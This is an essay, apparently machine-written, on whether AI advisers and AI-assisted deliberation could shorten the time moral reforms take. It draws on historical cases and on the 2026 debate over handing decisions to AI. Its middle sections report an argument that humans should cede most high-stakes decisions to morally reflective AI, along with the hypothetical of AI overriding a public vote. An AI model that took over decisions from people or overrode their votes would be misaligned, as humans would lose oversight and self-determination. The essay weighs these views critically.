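# Whether AI-Assisted Deliberation Could Shorten the Time Moral Reforms Take

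## What a reform lag is and why its length matters

A moral reform ends a practice that people have come to regard as wrong, such as slavery in the British Empire or footbinding in China (the tight binding of girls' feet to keep them small). Both practices went on for generations after opponents had organised against them, and scholars disagree about why. If reforms are slow because people reason badly or never hear the right arguments, artificial intelligence (AI) might speed them up. An AI moral adviser could inform, question or advise a person on a moral choice. In AI-assisted deliberation, AI could draft, summarise, mediate or argue in a group discussion or public consultation. But if reforms are slow because owners, rulers and older voters stand in the way, better arguments may change little.

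In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill expects AI to give society far more capacity for moral reflection than it has ever had, but he doubts that this would bring most people to the same moral views. Whether it would shorten reforms is a narrower question, and answering it requires a way to measure how long reforms take.

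### Dating the lag

The reform lag is the time from the first organised critique of a practice to its practical end in a given place. A critique is organised when people form a group or make a collective statement to end the practice. One author's objection does not count, because lone objectors appear very early for many practices. For example, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked the owning of slaves in the fourth century. The practical end comes when the practice has become rare, which may be well after the law changes.

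The length of a reform lag depends on which dates mark its start and end, as the case of British slavery shows. In 1688 four German settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, then an English colony, petitioned their fellow Quakers to stop enslaving people. In 1787 a committee formed in London to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act against slavery itself in 1833, but the act made most of the people it freed "apprentices", who still owed their former owners most of their working week. Apprenticeship ended in 1838.

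| Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1688, Germantown petition | 1776, Philadelphia Quakers ban slave-owning among members | 88 |
| 1688, Germantown petition | 1838, end of apprenticeship | 150 |
| 1787, London committee | 1807, ban on the British slave trade | 20 |
| 1787, London committee | 1838, end of apprenticeship | 51 |
| 1823, London society against slavery itself | 1838, end of apprenticeship | 15 |

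The length of the lag depends mostly on the starting date. Starting the count in 1688 instead of 1787 adds ninety-nine years, while ending it when the act took effect in 1834, instead of when apprenticeship ended, removes only four. The 150-year figure also mixes places, since the petition came from Pennsylvania and most of the apprentices were in the Caribbean. The 88-year count avoids that problem because the Quaker body that declined to act in 1688 is the one that banned slave-owning in 1776, but it describes change in a church, not a country.

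According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the petition's writers took it to three Quaker meetings. Two discussed it and the third, the Yearly Meeting, rejected it, though the National Park Service says it voted to take no stand. UCLA's *First formal protest against slavery filed in Pennsylvania in 1688* (2010) adds that the Yearly Meeting forwarded the petition to Quakers in London, who took no action and returned it. But according to the National Park Service's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, Quaker minutes record a plan to send it, and nobody has found direct evidence that anyone did. The document then dropped out of sight until Nathan Kite published it in *The Friend* in 1844, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Protest, 1688*, six years after British apprenticeship ended.

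So the long count includes about a century in which the critique had been written down but had no lasting campaign behind it. Quakers did keep objecting during that time, and Cadwalader Morgan, a minister in Merion, wrote his own protest in 1696. The short count leaves out that century, when better communication might have helped most. Neither figure is wrong, and it seems best to state both whenever they differ this much.

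Only completed reforms have a known lag. For a practice that has survived its critics so far, we know only the minimum, so an average over the famous successes will probably make reform look faster than it is. A lag also measures how quickly a change happened, not whether it was good. MacAskill points out that people shaped by modern values will naturally judge history to have moved in the right direction. Whatever shortens the lag for good reforms could shorten it for bad ones too.

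### What holds a reform up

Four kinds of constraint recur in explanations of slow reform:

- An informational constraint: people lack the facts or arguments against the practice, or have not heard or understood them.
- An economic constraint: people with power gain from the practice, or ending it is costly.
- An institutional constraint: laws, offices and voting rules let defenders of the practice block change.
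- A generational constraint: adults keep the views they formed when young, so opinion shifts only as older people die.

Most reforms faced several of these obstacles at once, so finding one present proves little. The important question is whether it was binding, meaning that removing it alone would have brought the reform sooner. This counterfactual test is demanding. Suppose a reform happens once three obstacles have gone, and that ignorance ends in year 20, a blocking vote in year 45 and the owners' interest in year 50. The reform comes in year 50. Ending the ignorance at the start would not bring it any sooner. Buying out the owners at the start would bring it five years sooner, when the blocking vote ends. If the last two obstacles had ended in the same year, neither would pass the test, although each was holding the reform up.

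Obstacles can also fall in sequence. For example, nobody might be able to work on the vote until the public is persuaded, or negotiate with the owners until the vote is winnable. The delays then add up, and time saved at any stage shortens the whole lag. Much of the disagreement about AI and reform is over whether obstacles are tackled in sequence or at the same time. Faster persuasion shortens the lag if they are tackled in sequence, but if they are tackled at the same time, it helps only when ignorance is the last obstacle to go.

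The Germantown petition shows how hard the test is to apply. Its failure looks informational, since the meetings shelved the document and later generations could not read it. But the historian Katharine Gerbner told the Inquirer that most Philadelphia Quakers owned enslaved people at the time, and the newspaper quotes another speaker, Julye, as saying that they "were not ready to question how they made their money". On that reading, the economic constraint came first, and the argument did not spread because the people who received it had reason not to pass it on. Printing a copy for every Quaker household might then have achieved little, though there is no way to test this.

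### Four steps inside "information"

The word "information" covers several steps that can fail separately. Somebody has to invent an argument, it has to spread to the people whose conduct is at issue, and they have to accept it and then act on it.

Inventing the argument seems to have been the easy part in Germantown, because the writers appealed to the rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated, which every reader already professed. But the argument failed to spread, and acceptance was partial even among Quakers who did oppose slavery. Gerbner notes that some of them still felt Black people did not belong in their families or communities. Action took longer still. In 1696 the Yearly Meeting advised members to be careful not to encourage the import of more enslaved people, and the ban on owning them came eighty years later.

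Separating the steps guards against two mistakes about the role of information. An argument can exist for centuries without reaching most people, so the long history of arguments against slavery does not rule out a lack of information as the obstacle. Nor is every unpersuaded person uninformed. Someone who understands the argument but rejects it because their income depends on the practice faces an economic constraint, and explaining the argument again will not remove it. The informational constraint covers invention, spreading and understanding, which is only part of acceptance. AI systems can already produce and translate arguments at very low cost, so the open questions mostly concern acceptance and action.

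### Option value and lock-in

A shorter lag matters first to the people a practice harms, because the harm ends sooner. Writers concerned with the very long-term future have a second reason to care, which comes from the option value argument for preventing human extinction. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. The argument is that we are unsure what is ultimately worth pursuing, and that preventing extinction preserves the chance to learn more and correct our mistakes.

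Nick Bostrom made an influential case in 2013 for the option value of avoiding extinction. He wrote that, given deep uncertainty about our aims, the best plan is probably to ensure a future humanity with great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely". MacAskill argued in 2014 that a surviving humanity could still choose later to die out or, more realistically, to shrink. Rozendal quotes both in a 2019 thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, but objects that survival is necessary for wise descendants, not sufficient. Rozendal argues that the option has value only if future people are both able and motivated to change course, and that such people would probably have a good future anyway. The section on this argument, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, allows for a few fringe exceptions.

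Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* by asking what future people would have to do better than us. They would need better values, better judgement about consequences, or more willingness and ability to act together on moral grounds. A little progress would not be enough, because they would have to pass a threshold on all of these before they held back from something like settling space. In the paper's model, option value is 0.07 when the value of the future has a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same point about the worst futures, whose inhabitants are the least likely to be able to stop and reflect. It also quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, a critic who grants that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction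 "quite a bit".

These critics mostly have in mind drastic choices, such as whether to settle space or whether humanity should continue at all. The broader claim that survivors can correct ordinary moral errors seems easier to defend, because people have done so before. But Rozendal's two conditions, motivation and ability, still apply. In 1688 the petitioners had the motivation, while the slave-owning majority had the ability. A reform lag is roughly the time it takes for the same people to have both, and the broader claim assumes that there will always be enough time for this to happen.

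Lock-in could make that assumption false. Here it means a state in which values or power arrangements become very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, explains why a sharper definition is difficult. If lock-in means a state that nobody *can* leave, the definition excludes rulers who could change their minds but never will. If it means any state that persists, the definition includes too much, and also excludes societies that keep changing within a narrow range. MacAskill prefers the definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. He concedes that this gives no bright line, since "notable" and "much less" are matters of degree.

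MacAskill describes several ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) might cause lock-in. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a fixed constitution, store copies of the AGI, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Leaders could extend their lives indefinitely. People could design their successors, AI or biological, to share their views. The last two routes bear on the generational constraint. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, these technologies would remove what had been ending bad practices, and some lags might never end. MacAskill is not certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future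 will fall by about a third this century.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that firms, cities and nations are already more or less immortal, yet their values change a great deal. The book favours making as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in, ideally through a "long reflection", a safe and stable period for debating what a good society would be. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a period could itself freeze values.

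Suppose an organised critique of some practice begins in year *c*, the reform lag is *L* years, and lock-in happens in year *K*. People correct the mistake only if *c* + *L* comes before *K*. Halving *L* helps if lock-in is coming, but may matter little in the long run if it is not. For mistakes that nobody has yet noticed, *c* lies in the future, and a short lag won't help if the critique starts too late. AI might shorten *L*, but it might also bring *K* closer.

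### Two hypotheses about what was scarce

Whether AI can shorten *L* depends on what made past lags long. One hypothesis is that good reasoning was scarce, and reforms came only once enough people had found, heard and accepted the case against a practice. *What We Owe the Future* leans toward this view. It names reason, reflection and empathy, and persuasion based on them, as the most important ways of improving moral views. It also gives a large part in the story of abolition to Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who endured ridicule for opposing slavery.

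The rival hypothesis is that reforms had to wait for something else: money to compensate owners, military or political power, or the passing of a generation. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) complains that MacAskill's account credits moral change with ending slavery and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. It objects that Lay gets attention while Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolt in Haiti, gets none. Hanson likewise doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in changing values. By 2025 MacAskill, writing with Moorhouse, took seriously three other possible explanations for the modern spread of liberal values: historical accident, industrial economies that rewarded such values, and trade that rewarded conformity. None of the three would give much reason to expect further progress after AGI.

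If reforms were slow because reasoning was scarce, they should follow exposure to the arguments, and people who meet good arguments should change their minds within their own lifetimes. If something else was scarce, there should be long periods when most people knew the case against a practice but nothing happened until prices, power or the people in charge changed, and support should divide more by interest than by knowledge. Different reforms may fit different patterns, and a single reform may fit each at different stages.

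Even if the evidence clearly favored the second hypothesis, it would not settle what to expect from the next reforms. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many past victims of discrimination and cruelty won change by persuading, protesting and striking on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain. Reforms for beings like these may have to depend on other people's reasoning alone, which earlier reforms never had to do.

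## Arguments that AI could speed moral learning, and the objections

In some proposals for using AI to improve moral judgement, AI informs or questions people, who still decide for themselves. In others, people hand high-stakes decisions to AI. Advice from AI could help an argument against a practice spread and win acceptance, but the people it persuades would still have to act. An AI that made the decisions itself could end a practice without first persuading the public, and proposals of this kind have attracted both the greatest hopes and the strongest opposition.

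### AI moral advisers

The case for AI moral advisers starts from the limits of human judgement. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) illustrates these limits with examples about giving to charity. One person gives without checking how the charity uses the money. Another picks a charity at home because its cause is more moving, although the money would do more good elsewhere. A third knows all this and still spends the money on frivolous things. An adviser could collect the facts the first person missed and point out the second person's bias. It might also suggest new ways of looking at a question, much as professional Go players improved after watching how AI programs played.

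As an argument about reform, this needs four premises:

1. People tolerate wrong practices partly because they lack facts, reason with bias or have never met the right argument.
2. AI can supply the facts and arguments and point out the bias.
3. People will consult AI about the practices in question and change their minds when it gives good reasons.
4. Enough of them will then act to end the practice.

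Premise 2 seems the safest. The third donor is already a problem for premise 4, since better information does little for someone who knows what to do and doesn't do it. Experiments on how chatbots affect moral judgement could partly test premise 3, but whether it holds also depends on how the adviser works.

In 2015 Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an AI adviser that would start from the user's own ranking of values. It would monitor the user's body, mental state and surroundings, and warn of anything likely to impair moral judgement. In a 2018 version by Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu, the user would choose a moral framework, and experts would set limits in advance so that nobody could get advice on acting immorally.

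An adviser like this could have been some use in Germantown. The petitioners argued from a rule their readers already professed, and an adviser given that rule could have told a slave-owning Quaker that he was breaking it. But it would have had little to tell an owner who openly ranked property above the rule. Landes and colleagues argue more generally that such advisers don't push people to question the values they entered. Users may even feel that the moral work is over once they have set up the adviser.

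In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that questions users about their reasons instead of telling them what to do. Landes and colleagues defend this approach by distinguishing deference from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she has deferred to him. If he points at the window instead, she sees the rain herself, and her belief does not depend on his being trustworthy. Similarly, an "authority machine" would tell a diner to order the vegan pizza, whereas an "inspiration machine" might ask why someone would choose it over the steak.

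Landes and colleagues give several reasons for preferring the second design. People who defer learn that something is wrong but not why, so they cannot extend the lesson to new cases. If they lose access to the adviser, they are no better off than before. Their moral skills may also weaken, as a sense of direction does in people who always navigate by GPS. Landes and colleagues also draw on Iskra Fileva, who argues that people who defer are free-riding on the moral work of their community, and that a community of deferrers is less likely to notice when its authority is wrong.

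These authors mostly want to know whether the user becomes a better person, and they put motives ahead of consequences. Someone who suffers under a practice has more interest in when it ends. If millions of people did what a sound adviser told them, the reform lag might be very short, whatever happened to their characters. But they would have to trust the adviser on exactly the questions where its advice was unwelcome, and Landes and colleagues doubt that such trust comes easily. A deferring public would also follow a mistaken adviser just as fast. Inspiration is probably slower for any one reform, but it may help with the next, since people who understand why one practice is wrong can recognise the same wrong elsewhere.

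### Disagreements about facts

Another argument is that AI could reduce moral disagreement by correcting factual beliefs and bad logic, without anyone having to take moral advice. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that much disagreement that seems moral is about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from what they call "transparent" errors, which are mistakes in reasoning from shared principles that people recognise once someone points them out. If most moral disagreement is of these two kinds, such corrections would bring people's views closer together without changing their basic values.

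This is the most modest of the arguments and probably the strongest. Its weakness is that a factual claim may not be the real reason for someone's position. A person who says that abolishing a practice would ruin the economy might drop the objection if AI showed that it wouldn't. But if they profit from the practice, they might find another objection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think that people's values differ more than their present agreement suggests. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful on almost any view of what ultimately matters, so people can agree on them without sharing values. People also have reason to conform, because odd moral opinions make it harder to trade and cooperate with others. And hardly anyone has reflected very far, so small differences in how people think could lead them much further apart if they reflected more.

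MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts are about whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to pursue it. That is much more demanding than a single reform, which only requires enough people to agree that one practice should end. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences can both vote to close a factory farm. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that rival views may share their top priorities and differ only on lower ones. So their pessimism doesn't apply to most ordinary reforms, though it would matter more once the widely shared improvements had been made.

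The evidence on conformity is a bigger problem for the idea that better reasoning speeds up moral reform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation against it after intense pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries abolished slave trading and slavery under pressure from Britain. In cases like these, beliefs changed after outside pressure had ended the practice, so better arguments could have sped up reform only by persuading those applying the pressure.

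### Whether human brains are the limit

Nick Bostrom speculates that progress is slow because the human cortex is unsuited to philosophy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares our most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", a passage that MacAskill and Moorhouse quote. If he is right, more human debate will not get far, but superintelligent AI, meaning AI that reasons far better than any person, might settle questions that people have failed to answer for millennia. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it very likely that AI will eventually do ethical reasoning better than any human. They imagine everyone running billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

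Bostrom's suggestion is hard to test. Philosophers may fail to agree because they are not intelligent enough, because the questions have no answer, or because nobody can check a proposed answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable way to check a claim about how to weigh one life against another. More intelligence would help with the first problem but might do little about the other two.

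Even if Bostrom is right, past reforms did not usually depend on answering such hard questions. People could object to slavery without solving population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Superhuman philosophy seems more likely to help with wrongs that nobody has noticed yet. It would bring forward the date of the first organised critique, *c*, without changing the lag *L*. Suppose AI found a convincing objection to a practice in 2030 that people would otherwise have found in 2080. If the lag stayed the same, the practice would end fifty years sooner, which could matter a great deal if lock-in were close.

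### Reflecting without agreeing

The hope that superintelligent advice would bring people together has to survive several objections, most of which MacAskill and Moorhouse raise themselves.

People will choose their own AI advisers and may choose ones that share their outlook. Companies could train advisers in many ways and give them many personalities, so everyone could find one that suits them. A Socratic assistant is the obvious remedy, but people have to want to use one. Landes and colleagues admit that facing one's own inconsistencies can be uncomfortable or even infuriating, and they leave it to designers to make users feel it is worth the effort.

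People may also not want the results of open-ended reflection. Philosophers distinguish wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting a particular thing that one thinks is best. An environmentalist may care about preserving nature and have no interest in an argument that something else matters more. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, replies that we already have reason to do what we would want if we were wiser, just as someone about to drink poison has reason not to, whether or not they know it is poison. That may be right, but people do not always do what they have reason to do, and the length of a reform lag depends on what they do.

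Self-interest is a further obstacle, because people can know what is right and still keep their money. The usual answer is that AI will make society so rich that moral spending will cost people little. This answer relies on AI increasing wealth rather than improving moral reasoning.

Finally, people may diverge as they reflect, even if none of them makes a mistake, because they have different starting points and would endorse different ways of reflecting. In the longer run, some might remain basically human while others alter their own minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe reflection as a partly random walk, in which people who begin close together tend to drift apart.

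Their main argument against convergence draws on the dispute over whether moral facts exist. MacAskill defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone happens to think. Antirealists deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that neither view gives much reason to expect people to converge:

- If realism is true, the correct ethics may well strike most people as strange or alien. Learning that it was correct would not necessarily make them want to act on it.
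- If antirealism is true, no moral facts exist to pull people's views together. The nearest thing to a correct view is what each person would prefer after ideal reflection, and different people could end up preferring different things.

Both halves of the argument are open to challenge. Some realists hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, in which case people who fully learned one would also care about it. An antirealist can point out that people share a biology and many of the same experiences, so their reflections need not lead to random conclusions. The argument is also weaker for reforms like abolition, whose supporters appealed to familiar values. It is strongest for recommendations that most people would find bizarre, such as intervening in nature on a large scale to reduce wild animals' suffering.

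### The case for handoff

Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay in June 2026 as a visiting scholar at Forethought. It accepts much of this pessimism about human reflection and draws a drastic conclusion, which is that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The essay gives three reasons:

- **Virtue.** Evolution was indifferent to morality when it shaped people, but developers can build AI with moral aims in mind, so AI could become far more compassionate and honest than we are.
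- **Competence.** A world with superintelligent AI will pose very hard problems, such as how to divide up the resources of space.
- **Speed.** Some of these decisions may have to come faster than any human could make them.

Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand control only to AI that reflects on moral questions and changes its values as a result, because AI that only enforced present values could make our mistakes permanent. The essay compares a world run on the right values, a world run on a compromise among reasonable values, and an unguided world like our own. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, which makes the unguided world worth under 1% of the best. These figures rest only on the author's judgement.

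Handoff should also wait for six conditions:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, either from its conduct when it could misbehave or from research on its internal workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in moral truth and a willingness to hold unpopular views. One test would be to ask professional philosophers whether AI had become better at philosophy than the best humans.
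- **No lock-in:** values that can change with new evidence.
- **Coherence:** stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which the essay thinks current AI lacks.
- **Intelligence:** enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more than ours before AI takes most of them.
- **Testing:** success at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

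These conditions mean that even this plan begins with advice. The essay also answers the main objections:

| Objection | Reply in the essay |
|---|---|
| Handoff takes power away from humans | Human rule might neglect far more digital minds than there are humans. People could keep the solar system while AI governed the rest of space. Democratic input may matter only because it improves decisions. |
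| AI might reach alien conclusions | Human values will also drift over long periods unless someone locks them in, which would be worse. |
| AI might be misaligned | Wait for strong evidence, then hand over by degrees. |
| A company or government could use handoff to seize power | Build the AI through an international project, or require the leading AIs from rival companies to agree. |
| Handoff could be irreversible | Keep a legal route for humans to take back control. Humans have locked in harmful institutions too. |
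| People advised by AI could do the job | Giving an amateur a veto over a chess champion's moves would make the play worse. |

Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that matters most for reform lags, which is that people would usually ignore AI advice on the questions where it mattered most. He argues that people who decide eating meat is wrong rarely stop, and that an AI urging drastic action for wild animals would get nowhere. He adds that societies make the changes they least oppose, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones they are most attached to. If so, AI advice would do least to speed the reforms that would otherwise take longest. This is a striking argument from someone so optimistic about AI's moral abilities, because it implies that people's reluctance to accept and act on moral conclusions delays reform more than a shortage of good reasoning does.

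Chess is an imperfect comparison because chess players agree on what counts as winning, and anyone can see who has won. In a moral dispute, the people holding the veto deny that the AI's proposal is better, and there is no result that would prove them wrong.

The proposal also requires people who would ignore an AI's advice about wild animals to give it the power to act on that advice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values they don't share, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more capable successor despite some disagreement. Rival groups might also strike a deal, each expecting the AI to side with it. Or governments could give political rights to digital minds, which would come to outnumber human voters. But each of these would itself be a contested reform with its own delay. Handing power to AI might make later reforms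 very fast, but the wait before that could be as long as the wait for any past reform.

Power might instead shift without any such decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it could weaken people's means of controlling society, including voting and consumer choice. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good handoff might look similar from the outside, but says the core difference is that morally scrupulous AI would be taking over, rather than AI that maximises profit. It is unclear whether anyone could steer a gradual process toward the scrupulous kind. Bentham's Bulldog responds that some steps, such as giving AI control of the legal system, would still need a deliberate decision.

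### The public dispute in 2026

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attacks this line of thought. His target is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory would favour giving the resources to them. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He names Adelstein as a utilitarian who wants to hand over control. He also imagines utilitarians at AI companies releasing AI that could override a public vote to keep humans in charge.

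The evidence that such people are common in the industry is thin. Hendrycks relies on the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Much of his other evidence consists of personal connections, such as marriages and a shared house, and he acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. His criticism also applies only partly to the handoff essay. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog would have AI act on a compromise among the theories people would reach after reflection, which need not be utilitarian. But he does defend the loss of human votes by appealing to the huge number of digital minds that might benefit, which is the kind of reasoning Hendrycks fears.

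Hendrycks would instead align AI with common-sense morality. He favours a theory called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This could hinder reform. Common sense in a slave-owning society accepted slavery, and most British voters in 1800 had little connection to the people enslaved in the Caribbean. Hendrycks allows for compassion toward strangers, so Eigenism does not imply indifference to them. Still, an AI that kept close to the common sense of that time would have done little to advance abolition. An AI that followed its makers' unusual ethics would also be dangerous, because it would push reforms that nobody else had agreed to.

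The heads of the AI companies took up the argument in November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also quoted an earlier statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

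Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) adds that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

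Under Amodei's distinction, ending a practice through law counts as governing, so moral reform would stay with people and AI could only advise. The other executives seem to agree in public, though their private expectations may differ. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October lecture that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will displace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson (2026), he said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not good, and he urged his audience to reject it.

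Amodei's appeal to self-determination is a serious reason to accept slower reform, but delay often harms those who have no say in the decision. In 1833, the enslaved people of the Caribbean had no vote in the Parliament that decided when they would be free. Animals and digital minds would be in the same position now.

### How much argument can settle

None of this reasoning produces a measurement, and judgements like these can change a great deal. MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, rose at least fivefold without any new data. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it at under 1% of what it could be. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that he raised this to nearly 10% after meeting some of the arguments in their essay, then settled on 5% to 10% after studying them more closely.

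Argument can establish that AI could shorten the time moral reforms take. Correcting factual mistakes is one plausible way, and no objection here rules it out. The size of the effect depends on whether ignorance was what was holding reform back, how much of the disagreement over a given practice is factual, how many people would use an adviser that challenged them, and how quickly elections and courts could act on a change of mind.

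## Case histories of how long reforms took and what held them up

Past reforms differ widely in how long they took. The table gives approximate reform lags for seven of them. Some of these lags end with a change in the law.

| Practice | First organised critique | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery, British Caribbean | 1787, London committee | 1838, end of apprenticeship | 51 |
| Slavery, United States | 1775, abolition society in Philadelphia | 1865, Thirteenth Amendment | 90 |
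| Slavery, Brazil | 1880, national anti-slavery society | 1888, abolition law | 8 |
| Voting closed to women, Britain | 1866, petition to Parliament | 1928, vote on the same terms as men | 62 |
| Voting closed to women, New Zealand | 1885, Women's Christian Temperance Union, which soon took up the vote | 1893, vote for all adult women | 8 |
| Footbinding, China | 1874, first society | about 1950 | about 76 |
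| Duelling, England | about 1842, anti-duelling association | 1852, last fatal duel | about 10 |

The shortest lags can mislead because they leave out earlier efforts elsewhere. Brazil's national antislavery society formed forty-two years after apprenticeship ended in the British Caribbean. Its members inherited arguments that others had made, and British naval pressure had already pushed Brazil to stop importing enslaved people in 1850. Duelling is a more extreme case. The Catholic Church's Council of Trent condemned it in 1563, and counting from then would give a lag of 289 years instead of 10, although England was already Protestant.

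People also tend to organise when they think they can win, so a campaign may not start until few obstacles remain. If AI made organising easier, campaigns would probably start earlier, and the measured time from the start of a campaign to reform could get longer even though the practice ended sooner.

### British slavery

Arguments against slavery existed long before anyone campaigned against it. The historian Christopher Brown points out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that late Roman and early medieval lawyers already thought slavery contrary to nature. European thinkers then held theories of natural rights for hundreds of years without applying them to enslaved Africans.

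In his account, the American Revolution changed this by making slavery useful in the argument over colonists' rights. Colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, and the Quaker publicist Anthony Benezet asked why those rights left out enslaved people. British writers called the colonists slave-owning hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was trying to free anyone, but slavery had become something a person could be blamed for, so opposing it now showed good character.

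From 1787, Thomas Clarkson gathered information about the slave trade by riding between ports such as Bristol and Liverpool, questioning sailors and buying shackles, thumbscrews and a tool for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. Few people in Britain had seen the inside of a slave ship. Abolitionists in Plymouth published a plan of one, the *Brookes*, which the London committee reissued in 1789. It showed how the 454 people the ship could legally carry would fit lying side by side, and its text reported that the ship had once carried 609. Within about five years of Clarkson's first journeys, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain were signing petitions against the trade.

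Parliament used the need for evidence as a reason to wait. The Privy Council, the king's advisers, reported on the slave trade in 1789, and members of the House of Commons then insisted on hearing witnesses themselves. They voted abolition down in 1791. In 1792 they agreed to end the trade by 1796, but the House of Lords wanted to hear evidence too and never finished doing so. By early 1793 Britain was at war with revolutionary France, and enslaved people had risen in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti). Opponents could portray any popular campaign as a step toward revolution, and the London committee almost stopped meeting.

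More evidence would not have satisfied people who asked for it in order to delay, so institutions seem to have been the main obstacle during the stall. Gathering evidence faster might still have helped earlier. Had Clarkson's evidence been ready two or three years sooner, the main votes would have come before the war with France and the revolt in Saint-Domingue. The Lords might have blocked the bill anyway, but this is the one point in the case where saving a little time could have prevented a much longer delay.

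The stall ended for reasons that had little to do with slavery. Prime Minister William Pitt died in 1806, and the next ministry included long-standing supporters of abolition such as Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox. Christopher Brown says that they came to office for other reasons and that abolition was one of the few things they achieved together. Parliament passed the 1807 Act during the ministry's roughly one year in office.

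After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, many campaigners expected that owners who could no longer buy new captives would have to treat enslaved people better, and that slavery would gradually become less harsh. That did not happen, and campaigners founded a society against slavery itself only in 1823. Better forecasting might have saved some of those sixteen years, but campaigners also held back out of caution, because attacking slavery meant attacking property.

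Between 1807 and 1832 slave owners had powerful friends in government. Christopher Brown says that when ministers proposed regulations, the owners' lobby drafted as much of them as it could. Members of the elite who disliked slavery also worried about what confiscating one kind of property would mean for other kinds. The Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote, brought in a Parliament far more open to abolitionists, although that was not its purpose. The 1833 Act that followed paid owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

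The payment suggests that the main obstacle by then was economic. An earlier offer might have worked, but Parliament would have had to find the money, and owners had less reason to settle while their allies held power. About five of the fifty-one years went on gathering evidence and rousing the public, and part of another sixteen was lost to a wrong prediction. For the remaining thirty or so, most of the public already agreed with the campaigners, so an AI moral adviser in 1800 would mostly have told British people what they already believed.

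### Footbinding

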